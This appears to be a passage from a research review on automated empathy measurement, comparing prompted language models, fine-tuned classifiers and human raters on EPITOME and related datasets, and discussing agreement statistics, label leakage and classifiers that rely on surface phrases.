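For several years, fine-tuning was the only approach that worked well. The 2020 classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, one for the post and one for the reply, and a layer that adds information from the post to the representation of the reply. Sharma and colleagues first trained both copies further on millions of TalkLife posts and responses, then fine-tuned them on three-quarters of the labelled data. On the Reddit test set, the classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.745 for Emotional Reactions, 0.626 for Interpretations and 0.726 for Explorations.

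Xu and Jiang compared such classifiers with prompted models on the same Reddit data. The prompted models included the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and two models from Flan, an openly available family that Google trained to follow instructions. The figures below are averages over the three scales, and the first row is calculated from Xu and Jiang's label counts.

| System | Use of labelled examples | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
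|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | None | 67.7 | 0.27 |
| Flan-UL2 | Zero-shot | 18.7 | 0.14 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Zero-shot | 62.6 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 65.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | One example per grade | 61.3 | 0.46 |
| EPITOME classifier, retrained | Fine-tuned | 85.8 | 0.71 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Fine-tuned | 88.9 | 0.77 |

GPT-4's macro-F1 was well above 0.27, which shows that its grades depended on the text. But someone who only wanted the largest number of correct grades would have done better without GPT-4. Worked examples didn't help much. Xu and Jiang suggest that the task needs background knowledge that may be scarce in training text, and that long inputs are hard for models to process.

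Another likely reason fine-tuned classifiers score higher is that they learn from the training data how often these annotators used each grade, which isn't the same as grasping empathy better. On Interpretations, annotators gave the weak grade to about 19 replies in the test set, whereas Flan-T5-XXL's precision and recall imply that it gave that grade to nearly 190. A reader who sees "strong, weak or no communication" would reasonably expect plenty of replies in the middle, but EPITOME has hardly any, partly because of how the annotation form worked. A prompted model has no access to the training data that would show this.

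### Current models on therapy transcripts

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on transcripts of real therapy sessions from Alexander Street, a subscription collection. To study how clients respond to therapists, they wanted to measure what therapists do across 243,407 turns of speech, too many for any team to grade by hand. For the empathy scales, the prompt included the therapist's turn and the client's two previous turns. The researchers ran each prompt three times and averaged the grades.

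To check the grades, three students rated 50 turns on each scale. The students were native English speakers who were studying psychology or had taken at least two relevant courses, and they attended a training workshop first. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when ratings match perfectly and falls when raters rank the items differently or when one is consistently more generous. GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, did the main grading:

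| Scale | Students with one another (ICC) | GPT-4o-mini with students (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | 0.634 | 0.601 |
| Interpretations | 0.763 | 0.749 |
| Explorations | 0.826 | 0.732 |

On two of the scales, the model came close to the students' own level of agreement. However, this form of ICC measures the reliability of the average of several ratings, and averaging cancels out a lot of individual disagreement. Calculating back from three raters gives a single student's reliability as about 0.37 for Emotional Reactions, 0.52 for Interpretations and 0.61 for Explorations. The model's result therefore doesn't mean that any one student would usually have given the same grade as the model.

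The sample probably also inflates everyone's scores. Chen and colleagues selected turns to balance the labels, and raters agree more easily when the items differ clearly. The ICC could be lower in an ordinary session, where many turns contain no empathy.

They then gave the same prompts to five more models, without adapting the wording to any of them. The last column of the table averages the results for empathy with those for rapport, emotion, self-disclosure and reflective listening.

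| Model | Mean ICC, three empathy scales | Mean ICC, all five kinds of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.844 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.824 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.789 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.698 | 0.713 |

The five newer models all beat GPT-4o-mini on empathy, but I would not rank them against one another on this evidence.

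The five models' scores differ by at most 0.07, which is less than the width of GPT-4o-mini's confidence intervals on the three separate scales (0.11 to 0.15). Model choice mattered more for clients' emotions, where agreement on anxiety was 0.465 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.748 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Chen and colleagues take the small spread as evidence that accuracy depends on the prompts and the coding frameworks behind them, not on any one company's model. But the spread would also be small if current models could all follow any sensible description of empathy. Separating the two explanations would require varying the prompt as well as the model. The researchers note that their raters were not clinicians, and they recommend the measures for large-scale research, not clinical guidance.

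The same prompts also gave a correlation of 0.77 with the human grades on EPITOME's Reddit data, pooled over the three scales. This is not comparable with fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL's macro-F1 of 0.77, because a model that graded every reply one step too high would have a perfect correlation but no correct grades. Pooling also raised the correlation, which averaged 0.70 when calculated separately for each scale, and the team had refined the prompts on the same data.

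Prompted models have also graded replies outside mental-health settings. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) adapts two EPITOME scales to r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. It merges the weak and strong grades into a single "yes". The LLM scored an F1 of 0.92 for Interpretations and 0.73 for Emotional Reactions, where it missed about a third of the positive cases. Merging the grades removes the rare-label problem but loses the distinction between claiming to understand and showing it. The 0.92 also depends on how common interpretations are. If 85 per cent of comments contained one, always answering "yes" would score the same.

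Which scale is hardest depends partly on the metric. Emotional Reactions had the lowest agreement in the therapy transcripts and the lower F1 on r/AmITheAsshole. In the 2020 Reddit results, it had the lowest accuracy, but Interpretations had the lowest macro-F1.

The order may reverse again when models have to make finer distinctions. Jisun had two LLMs, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot, rate replies written by three small chatbots on scales from 1 to 7. The two judges agreed well on affective empathy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84) but much less on cognitive empathy (−0.02 to 0.44). The judges' instructions were not identical, and the chatbots' replies may have varied less than the therapists' turns did. Even so, models that show good agreement on a balanced three-grade test may not be able to rank replies that are all fairly similar.

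### Zero-shot models against trained classifiers on emotion labels

The most careful recent comparison of zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers covers emotions, not empathy. Piccolo and colleagues tested systems on ten social-media datasets in five languages, with four possible labels: joy, sadness, anger and fear. Three zero-shot systems scored highest. They were GPT-6 Luna and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The researchers compared these with small multilingual models they had fine-tuned on each dataset.

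The three leading systems averaged a macro-F1 of 0.706 to 0.708, against 0.717 for a classifier trained on the dataset in question. The difference is not statistically significant, but the test sets were too small to exclude a gap of four or five points (0.04 to 0.05). The average also hides large differences in both directions:

| Dataset | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | Classifier trained on this dataset | Same classifier trained on other datasets |
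|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER (German) | 0.854 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| GoEmotions (English) | 0.563 | 0.778 | 0.517 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.553 |

The amount of training data may explain part of the contrast, since GoEmotions has 24,802 training texts and BRIGHTER only 1,388. Labelling conventions may also explain some of it. The "joy" label in GoEmotions combines many more specific positive emotions, and one of the decision models assigned 306 of the 2,034 joyful test texts to anger and 169 to sadness. The researchers suggest that a trained classifier learns how "joy" is labelled in a particular dataset, while a zero-shot system applies a more general idea of it. They can't separate the two explanations with only one large dataset.

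EPITOME may or may not favour zero-shot models. Its Reddit portion is small, like BRIGHTER, which should help them. But it has conventions that a reader might not guess, such as counting an account of the supporter's own anxiety attacks as a strong Interpretation. A prompt can include that rule, though it can't easily convey everything annotators learned from phone calls and feedback on their practice items.

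The last column of the table shows what happens when a trained classifier is reused on another dataset. It scored 16 points lower on average, which put it about 15 points below the leading zero-shot systems. At least for emotions, a good written definition may therefore be a better guide to a new forum than labels learned from a different one.

### Wording, label order and repeated runs

Piccolo and colleagues also ran every zero-shot system with four versions of the question, changing the wording each time and reordering the options so that each emotion appeared once in every position. For the three leading systems, macro-F1 typically varied by about one point between versions. For Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, it varied by about seven, and on one small dataset the best and worst versions were 31 points apart. Testing only one version could therefore have given a misleading score for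 that model.

Qwen did poorly partly because it chose the first label too often. It picked the first of the four options in nearly 36 per cent of its answers, when an unbiased model would have done so about 25 per cent of the time. The leading systems stayed within about one percentage point of an even split.

This may help explain the early Flan results. Xu and Jiang's prompt lists "strong" first, and on Interpretations, Flan-UL2 rated about three-quarters of the replies "strong" and never correctly answered "none". A bias toward the first option would produce that pattern, but so would a low threshold for what counts as understanding. Running the prompt again with the options reversed would distinguish between these explanations.

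A prompt can also ask the model to explain its grade. Chen and colleagues had the model write its explanation first, and report that requiring it to cite specific phrases made scoring more consistent. They also found that simplifying a definition reduced noise more than elaborating it did. They give no figures for either effect, and Piccolo and colleagues switched off GPT-6 Luna's reasoning, so these studies don't show how much reasoning helps.

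Even with an unchanged prompt, a model can give different answers. When Piccolo and colleagues repeated all four versions, GPT-6 Luna gave the same label 95.4 per cent of the time. Its overall score barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. At that rate, though, about 28 grades would change between runs on a test set of 617 replies, which is more than the number of weak Interpretations in it. Averaging three runs, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this noise but doesn't correct a bias that all three runs share, such as grading too generously.

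### Could the models have seen the answers?

Anyone can download EPITOME's Reddit replies and their labels, but the TalkLife portion requires a licence. Xu and Jiang, Jisun, and Chen and colleagues used the Reddit portion, as did Kumar and colleagues when they compared models with experts. Companies rarely disclose exactly what they train their models on, so any recent model could have been trained on the test items. Piccolo and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their public emotion datasets.

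Leakage is most serious if a model has memorised which grade goes with which reply, because its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles new replies. It matters less if the model has only read the Reddit threads, which contain the replies but not their grades, or the 2020 paper, which gives definitions that the prompt supplies anyway.

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the labels, since it should then have scored above 65 per cent accuracy. Its results don't show whether later models memorised them. The therapy transcripts offer some reassurance about those models, because their ratings still agreed fairly well with the students' ratings, which were made specifically for the study and can't have been learned from EPITOME.

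Several tests could look for memorised labels directly:

- Researchers could compare a model's scores on Reddit and TalkLife. The two sources differ in difficulty, so they would need a classifier with no exposure to either test set as a control. A model with an unusually large advantage on Reddit would be suspect.
- They could label new replies, written after the model's training ended, under the same manual. A sharp drop in score would suggest memorisation, although a change in how people write on the forum could also cause one.
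- They could show the model the start of a reply from the dataset and ask it to continue. Word-for-word continuations would prove that it had seen the text, but not the label.
- They could change a rule in the prompt, for example by making advice count as a weak Emotional Reaction. A model that follows the instructions should change its grades, while one that relies on remembered labels would tend to keep the old ones.

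The last test is easy to run and would also detect a subtler problem. A model may have learned a general idea of what researchers call empathy and apply it regardless of the prompt. It could then score well on EPITOME without having memorised any labels, but it would do badly with a manual that defines empathy differently.

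## How far do experts, crowdworkers and models agree on the labels?

The scores in the previous section compare models with human labels, so they depend on whether people agree on those labels. Kumar and colleagues tested this by asking communication experts, crowdworkers and LLMs the same questions about the same conversations. Their main model agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. But the experts agreed much more closely on whether a supporter had asked questions than on whether the supporter had shown understanding.

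### How weighted kappa works

Suppose two raters grade 40 replies for Interpretations, from 0 (none) to 2 (strong):

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| A gives 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| A gives 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The two raters match on 16 + 5 + 7 = 28 replies, or 70 per cent. Kumar and colleagues weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a one-step disagreement counts as 1 and a two-step disagreement as 4. These raters differ by one step ten times and by two steps twice, for a total penalty of 10 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 18.

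Weighted kappa compares that total with the penalty expected by chance. If both raters gave each grade as often as before but assigned the grades at random, A would give a 0 and B a 2 on about 5 replies (20 × 10 / 40). Repeating this calculation for every cell and adding up the penalties gives an expected total of 55. Weighted kappa is 1 − 18/55, or 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

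Kappa would rise to 0.78 if all 12 disagreements were one step apart, and fall to 0.13 if all 12 were two steps apart. In both cases the raters could keep the same totals and still match on 70 per cent of replies, so simple accuracy would be the same. Kappa also falls when one rater is consistently more generous, even if both put the replies in the same order. It can also be low when nearly every reply deserves the same grade, because random grading then produces few disagreements too.

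A benchmark with one "correct" label per reply counts every other label as the model's mistake. On Interpretations, two of the experts in the study agreed at only 0.26. A model that copied one of them perfectly would score 0.26 against the other and appear to fail. A kappa of 0.60 can therefore be a weak or a strong result, depending on how closely experts agree on that question.

### Three experts, 200 conversations

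Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, each with its own set of questions:

- **EmpatheticDialogues:** three questions about the listener's replies (empathy, relevance and fluency), on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **EPITOME:** the three usual scales, applied to Reddit replies.
- **Perceived Empathy:** nine questions, from 1 to 7, about written responses to someone's personal difficulty. Most ask how the response would make that person feel, for example understood, validated or cared for.
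- **Lend an Ear:** six questions, from 1 to 5, about longer chats in which people supported a simulated partner with a problem at work. Three of the questions concern faults, such as dismissing the partner's emotions.

The experts were three of the paper's authors, two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each expert judged 50 conversations for each of 21 questions, making 1,050 judgements. The three experts made 3,150 judgements in total, as did three LLMs. The 2,844 crowd annotations came mostly from the original datasets.

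The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, and 0.60 between the main model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the middle rating of the three experts. The preprint gives the median between crowdworkers and experts as 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. The 21 values it lists have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 is probably a mistake.

The medians hide a lot of variation between questions:

| Question | Between experts (three pairs) | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
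|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical Advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging Elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional Reactions (EPITOME) | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Demonstrating Understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
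| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing Emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

*Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, and Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that models judge empathy "almost as well as human experts". This fairly summarizes the medians, but the difference between 0.60 and 0.58 does not show that the model was slightly better than the experts.

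The 0.58 measures agreement between one expert and another, whereas the 0.60 measures agreement between the model and a combination of all three experts, which smooths out individual quirks. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) warns about this problem when comparing LLM judges with an average of two clinically trained raters. A fairer test would compare each expert with the midpoint of the other two, then compare the model with the same midpoints.

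The model's prompt included a long tutorial on empathic communication, with guidance such as validating feelings before solving problems and asking permission before giving advice. The tutorial presented the research team's own reading of the literature. The prompt also included three examples from the relevant dataset with the experts' scores. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect how well the model learned these particular experts' views, and a model given a zero-shot prompt might agree with them less.

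The preprint's supplement, which compares models and prompts, lists slightly lower few-shot figures for Gemini, with a median of 0.53. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a median of 0.52 and GPT-4o has 0.40. All three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the gap between them, which suggests that the tutorial and examples did not guarantee near-expert agreement.

The model tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation was 0.67, compared with only 0.17 for crowdworkers. Dismissing Emotions is a worrying exception. The experts agreed moderately on when a supporter was dismissing feelings, but the model barely agreed with them, and in the supplement none of the three models' agreement with the experts exceeded 0.14. This question matters more than most to anyone using these models to screen for harmful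 replies.

### Asking questions and showing understanding

Explorations is easy to agree on because a question is visible in the text. The experts also agreed well on giving advice and on shifting the focus to oneself. Their median kappa on Interpretations was only 0.29. Of the 21 questions, only fluency, which has little to do with empathy, had a lower median (0.28).

Two of the experts agreed on Interpretations at 0.62, above the study's threshold for high agreement, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. This looks more like one expert using a different standard for what counts as communicating understanding than random carelessness by all three, which would tend to lower every figure.

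Lend an Ear uses a more concrete question about understanding, which is how far the supporter demonstrated it by paraphrasing, but agreement was still only moderate. The experts agreed more on whether a response would make someone feel understood, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.62, so higher agreement on understanding is possible. But answers to this question overlap heavily with answers to the others in its set, so the agreement may have little to do with understanding in particular.

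Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap between questions with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the answers to one question can be predicted from the answers to the others. A value above 10 means that the other answers account for more than 90 per cent of the variation in that question's answers. Eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions exceeded 10, as did all three EmpatheticDialogues questions. Experts would produce this pattern if they formed one overall impression of a response and gave it similar marks for "understood", "validated" and "cared for". Two experts with similar overall impressions would then appear to agree on nine qualities when they had agreed on only one or two.

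This makes it hard to treat a high EPITOME score as evidence of understanding. Explorations has the most reliable labels, but a model could do well on it by noticing questions. Interpretations is closest to what people hope the benchmark measures, but its labels are the least reliable of the three. Gemini's kappa of 0.59 on Interpretations mostly shows that its ratings fell near the middle of those from three people who disagreed, and it can't show that the middle rating was right.

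### Were the crowdworkers too generous?

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. On EPITOME, crowdworkers found strong Interpretations in half of the sampled conversations, while the experts found them in a fifth. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give supporters credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words.

In one Lend an Ear chat, the supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Crowdworkers disagreed about the same line. One thought it validated the person's feelings and another that it invited them to say more, while a third took it as a sign of understanding and a fourth found it dismissive, as the experts had. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker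 saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way, but some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers, which made an outlier more likely.

An EPITOME example is less clear. A supporter told a lonely poster that "Being alone is difficult" and mentioned having reconnected with an old friend. The experts graded the reply as a weak Interpretation, citing the first remark, while the crowdworker graded it as strong, citing the one about the friend. Kumar and colleagues treat the crowdworker's grade as a lapse because the remark about the friend doesn't directly communicate anything about feelings. However, EPITOME's manual counts describing a similar experience as a strong Interpretation. The crowdworker had trained on that manual and was probably following it, while the experts had received only a brief overview of each framework. At least some of the "inflation" on this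 scale may come from experts and crowdworkers applying different rules.

The EPITOME crowdworkers also agreed with the experts more than the overall median suggests. Their kappa with the experts was 0.70 on Emotional Reactions and 0.37 on Interpretations, both higher than the median between experts. They fell clearly short of that median only on Explorations. Kumar and colleagues cite this shortfall to argue that training crowdworkers does not close the gap with experts, but the results on the other two scales are evidence against this.

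Lay people can also tell better replies from worse ones in some settings. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a later study by most of the same team, participants reliably judged responses to be more empathic when they met established communication criteria. Generous raters can still rank replies sensibly, though their generous scores lower weighted kappa. Experts may not be the right standard anyway, since the crowd's ratings in the Perceived Empathy data were closer to the seekers' own. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) uses lay annotators, arguing that they suit the task better than clinicians because patients are the ones who perceive the empathy.

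### How F1 can hide or exaggerate agreement

Kumar and colleagues also scored the same ratings with F1, treating the experts' median rating as the correct answer. Individual experts averaged an F1 of 63.9 on EPITOME's questions and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's, whereas weighted kappa was higher for Perceived Empathy. The order reverses mainly because EPITOME has three grades and Perceived Empathy has seven. F1 counts a 5 and a 6 out of 7 as a complete miss, even though the two ratings nearly agree. Exact matches are also more likely by chance when there are fewer options.

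Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by splitting a scale into "yes" and "no", but the result then depends on where they split it. When one expert and the crowd rated whether a response would make someone feel accepted, their F1 was 16.4 across all seven grades. With two categories, F1 averaged 68.4 and ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off. For every Perceived Empathy question, F1 reached 100 at some cut-off. If nobody gives the lowest mark, for instance, splitting the scale between 1 and 2 puts every response in the same category and guarantees perfect agreement.

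Weighted kappa is a better summary here, but it has weaknesses too. Each figure in the table rests on 50 conversations, so small differences between them mean little. A low kappa may also reflect a lack of variety in the sample rather than disagreement between raters. Reporting the full table of ratings, like the one for raters A and B above, would let readers see which explanation applies.

### Would longer training fix it?

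Agreement on understanding may be low only because the raters had too little preparation. Kumar and colleagues interpret their own figures this way, calling them a conservative lower bound. Communication researchers normally write a detailed coding manual and practise until the coders reach an agreed standard, but these experts had minimal training on each framework. The paper cites earlier work in which trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 on a scale of how well a message acknowledges someone's feelings and perspective. EPITOME's own annotators, who had more training on the manual, averaged a kappa of 0.69.

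Chi and colleagues provide more recent support. They gave two raters from a professional counselling programme a detailed rubric for grading chatbot replies to Reddit posts. The raters decided whether each of nine behaviours was present, then rated its strength from 1 to 4. The researchers grouped the behaviours into three factors. On 60 replies, the raters agreed at 0.80 on soothing the seeker and 0.69 on offering a different perspective. Agreement on endorsement (agreeing with the seeker's account of who or what is to blame) was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Lay raters using an adapted rubric had individual reliabilities below 0.30 on all three factors.

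Trained raters with a good manual can agree strongly on some parts of support, although averaging three behaviours into each factor also makes the scores steadier than EPITOME's single grades. The same raters, using the same manual, agreed much less on endorsement, which a supporter can imply while only acknowledging a feeling.

The strongest evidence against the training explanation comes from psychiatry. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session of practice and discussion, the psychiatrists rated the responses on eight 5-point scales with detailed descriptions. Single-rater reliability, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and was 0.204 for empathy and validation.

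Most of the disagreement came from some psychiatrists scoring consistently higher than others. On empathy, the most generous psychiatrist's scores averaged 1.24 points more than the strictest's. On a scale for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, the strictest gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that the most generous gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, the strict rater said a response deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI. The generous rater was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

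The psychiatrists also differed in how closely their ratings on one scale tracked their ratings on another. One psychiatrist's ratings of empathy and of stated limits correlated at 0.901, as if the two were nearly the same quality. Another's correlated at 0.051.

Jafari and colleagues grant that longer practice might have made the ratings more consistent, but argue that the remaining differences came from clinical philosophies that no rubric would reconcile. The interviews make this plausible, but with three raters, each philosophy is represented by one person, and people can invent reasons for their ratings afterwards. The agreement figures may also be low partly because replies from current chatbots probably vary less than forum replies do, which lowers this kind of statistic even when raters are careful.

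A better manual could have removed much of the disagreement about stated limits, probably with one sentence saying whether an explicit reminder is necessary. But writing that sentence would have meant choosing between two defensible views of what a chatbot owes its users, and higher agreement afterwards would not be evidence that the choice was right. Similarly, raters would agree more on Interpretations if paraphrasing always counted as understanding, but they would also have to give full marks to a reply that repeats the seeker's words without showing any understanding of them.

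### Is disagreement error or information?

When raters disagree, researchers usually average the ratings or take a majority vote. This makes sense if the differences are careless mistakes, and with enough raters it gives stable numbers. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, the reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales, but the estimated reliability of averaged ratings was 0.79 to 0.84. However, an average can be stable even when the raters hold different views. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, each for principled reasons, the average of 3 doesn't represent either one's judgement.

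Chen, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy Prediction from Diverse Perspectives*, studied how much readers differ in the empathy they feel. They collected 301 stories from people about places where they felt excluded or less safe. Another 1,157 people wrote about a similar kind of place where they felt welcome or safe, then rated their empathy for one or more of the first group's stories on a scale up to 100. The 3,234 ratings averaged 55. Ratings of the same story typically had a standard deviation of 23, and the highest and lowest were 67 points apart on average. One person's ratings of different stories varied less, with a mean standard deviation of 13.

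A model given only the story could hardly predict the ratings (correlation of 0.02). Adding the rater's own story raised the correlation to 0.40. Three LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached correlations of at most 0.09, even with both stories in the prompt.

These results show that a single empathy score for a story would describe few of its readers, but they don't prove that the readers' perspectives explain the differences. In a version with extra training data, the correlation was 0.55 for raters whose other ratings had been in the training set and 0.13 for new raters, so the model may have learned mainly which raters tend to give high scores. The ratings also concern what readers felt about a story, so they can't show that people would disagree as much about the empathy expressed in a reply.

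LLMs' answers tend to vary less than people's. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 2,586 crowdworkers who had rated their empathy for personal stories from 1 to 5. The model's average was higher (3.62 against 3.23) and its standard deviation was lower (0.75 against 1.07). Fine-tuning it on 80 stories, with details about the readers, brought its average close to the crowdworkers' but didn't make it much better at predicting how a particular person would rate a particular story. Its correlation with individual human ratings stayed low, at 0.22.

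*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are unsure where people disagree. The researchers took 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each labelled by three to five people choosing from 28 categories. Four zero-shot models each labelled every comment 40 times, with varying amounts of randomness. Including a second dataset of emotion ratings, the study collected 640,000 model responses. For each comment, the researchers compared how often people chose each emotion with how often each model did.

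They measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose two people label a comment "annoyance" and one labels it "amusement". A model that always answers "annoyance" has a divergence of 0.19, and one that always answers "amusement" has 0.46. The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59, so they did worse than a model that misses only the minority label. A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on GoEmotions averaged 0.30.

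The models' uncertainty also matched people's only loosely. The spread of a model's answers correlated with the spread of the human labels at 0.20 to 0.24 for the zero-shot models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. The zero-shot models diverged substantially from the annotators even on comments where all the annotators agreed (0.31 to 0.56), which suggests that the models were also using the labels differently.

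These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each comment has only three to five labels, so a second group of people wouldn't exactly reproduce the first group's distribution either, and the study doesn't measure how much the two groups would differ. The sample deliberately included many disputed comments, and the zero-shot models were small or inexpensive. If any of the 2,000 comments were also in RoBERTa's training data, its advantage comes partly from memorization. Inoshita and colleagues also stress that asking one model repeatedly doesn't simulate a group of people with different backgrounds. Still, a model's consistent answers don't show that people would agree.

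EPITOME can't be used for this kind of comparison because only one crowdworker graded each Reddit reply. It doesn't show which "strong" Interpretations another trained rater would have called weak, and a classifier that scores well on it may have learned some of the annotators' personal habits as well as the manual. Several independent labels for each reply, published separately, would let researchers compare a model with each rater. Asking the same raters again a few weeks later would help to separate error from real disagreement. If a rater changes their answer, the first one was probably a slip or a close call, but two raters who keep giving different answers are likely to be applying different standards.

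## Do classifiers take in the situation or only the wording of the reply?

To judge a reply, a reader has to work out what the news means to the person who wrote it. "That's terrible, I'm sorry" would baffle someone who writes "I got promoted!" but would be kind to someone who had just missed a promotion. It would also suit the bereaved poster who got the job and cried every night, so spotting the word "promotion" isn't enough.

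*Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2023) gives the promotion exchange as an example of what empathy benchmarks should include. Its experiments suggest that older classifiers rely largely on the wording of the reply, perhaps partly because of the labels. Researchers have hardly tested current language models for this.

### A classifier that never sees the post

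Lee and colleagues built a classifier that reads only the reply. It stores the rationales that EPITOME's annotators highlighted in the training data as example phrases, with a separate set for each scale. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, converts each stored phrase and each sentence of a new reply into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then looks for the closest match:

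score for a scale = highest similarity between any sentence in the reply and any stored phrase for that scale

The reply "I would also be upset. How are you now?" scores high on Interpretations if the stored phrases for that scale include "I'd be upset too", and high on Explorations if they include "How are you?" for that one. It probably scores low on Emotional Reactions. A second simple model converts these scores into grades of none, weak or strong. Neither step uses the seeker's post.

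On the Reddit data, this program was more accurate than the EPITOME classifier on every scale:

| Scale | Accuracy, EPITOME classifier (%) | Accuracy, reply only (%) | Macro-F1, EPITOME classifier | Macro-F1, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | 79.4 | 88.3 | 0.745 | 0.595 |
| Interpretations | 84.0 | 92.7 | 0.626 | 0.627 |
| Explorations | 92.6 | 95.3 | 0.726 | 0.615 |

The reply-only program's macro-F1, though, was much lower on Emotional Reactions and Explorations, and about the same on Interpretations. All three of its scores are below 0.667, the maximum for a program that never uses one of the three grades. Given its high accuracy, the most likely explanation is that it almost never identified the rarest grade on each scale.

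The accuracy figures are also surprisingly high. If the annotators' average kappa of 0.69 held for Interpretations on Reddit, two of them would agree on only about 83 per cent of replies, yet a program that compares sentences matched the reference labels on 92.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues averaged results over ten random splits of the data but took the EPITOME classifier's scores from the 2020 paper, so the two systems were not tested on the same replies. That alone probably can't explain the gap of nearly nine points between them. The code is public, and someone should reproduce the result before others rely on it.

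Lee and colleagues also had the program find the words that justify each grade, and report an improvement of up to 16.7 points over the EPITOME classifier. That margin is less impressive compared with a baseline they also report, which always gives the majority answer, presumably by highlighting nothing. On Emotional Reactions, this baseline has a word-level F1 of 67.0, compared with 53.6 for the EPITOME classifier and 70.3 for the reply-only program. On Interpretations, the baseline and the reply-only program tie at 54.9.

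With as few as three stored phrases per scale, the program could still compete with the EPITOME classifier at finding rationales. The phrases included "I'm sorry" for Emotional Reactions, "I know how you feel" for Interpretations and "What happened?" for Explorations. Lee and colleagues chose them by looking at the test results, so the program might score worse on new replies. They expect it to fail on sarcasm and on hostile near-matches, such as "What's the matter with you?"

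### Stock phrases in unrelated conversations

The reply-only program gets most EPITOME grades right without the post, but the EPITOME classifier receives the post and may still use it. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 casual chats from the PersonaChat dataset and 1,000 technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They inserted one of the three stock phrases for a scale into each reply, which usually made the reply nonsensical, and ran the classifier on the result.

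| Inserted phrase | Casual chats labelled empathetic | Support chats labelled empathetic |
|---|---|---|
| One of three for Emotional Reactions | 997 | 992 |
| One of three for Explorations | 969 | 994 |
| One of three for Interpretations | 695 | 444 |
| Always "I feel the same way" (Interpretations) | 990 | 989 |

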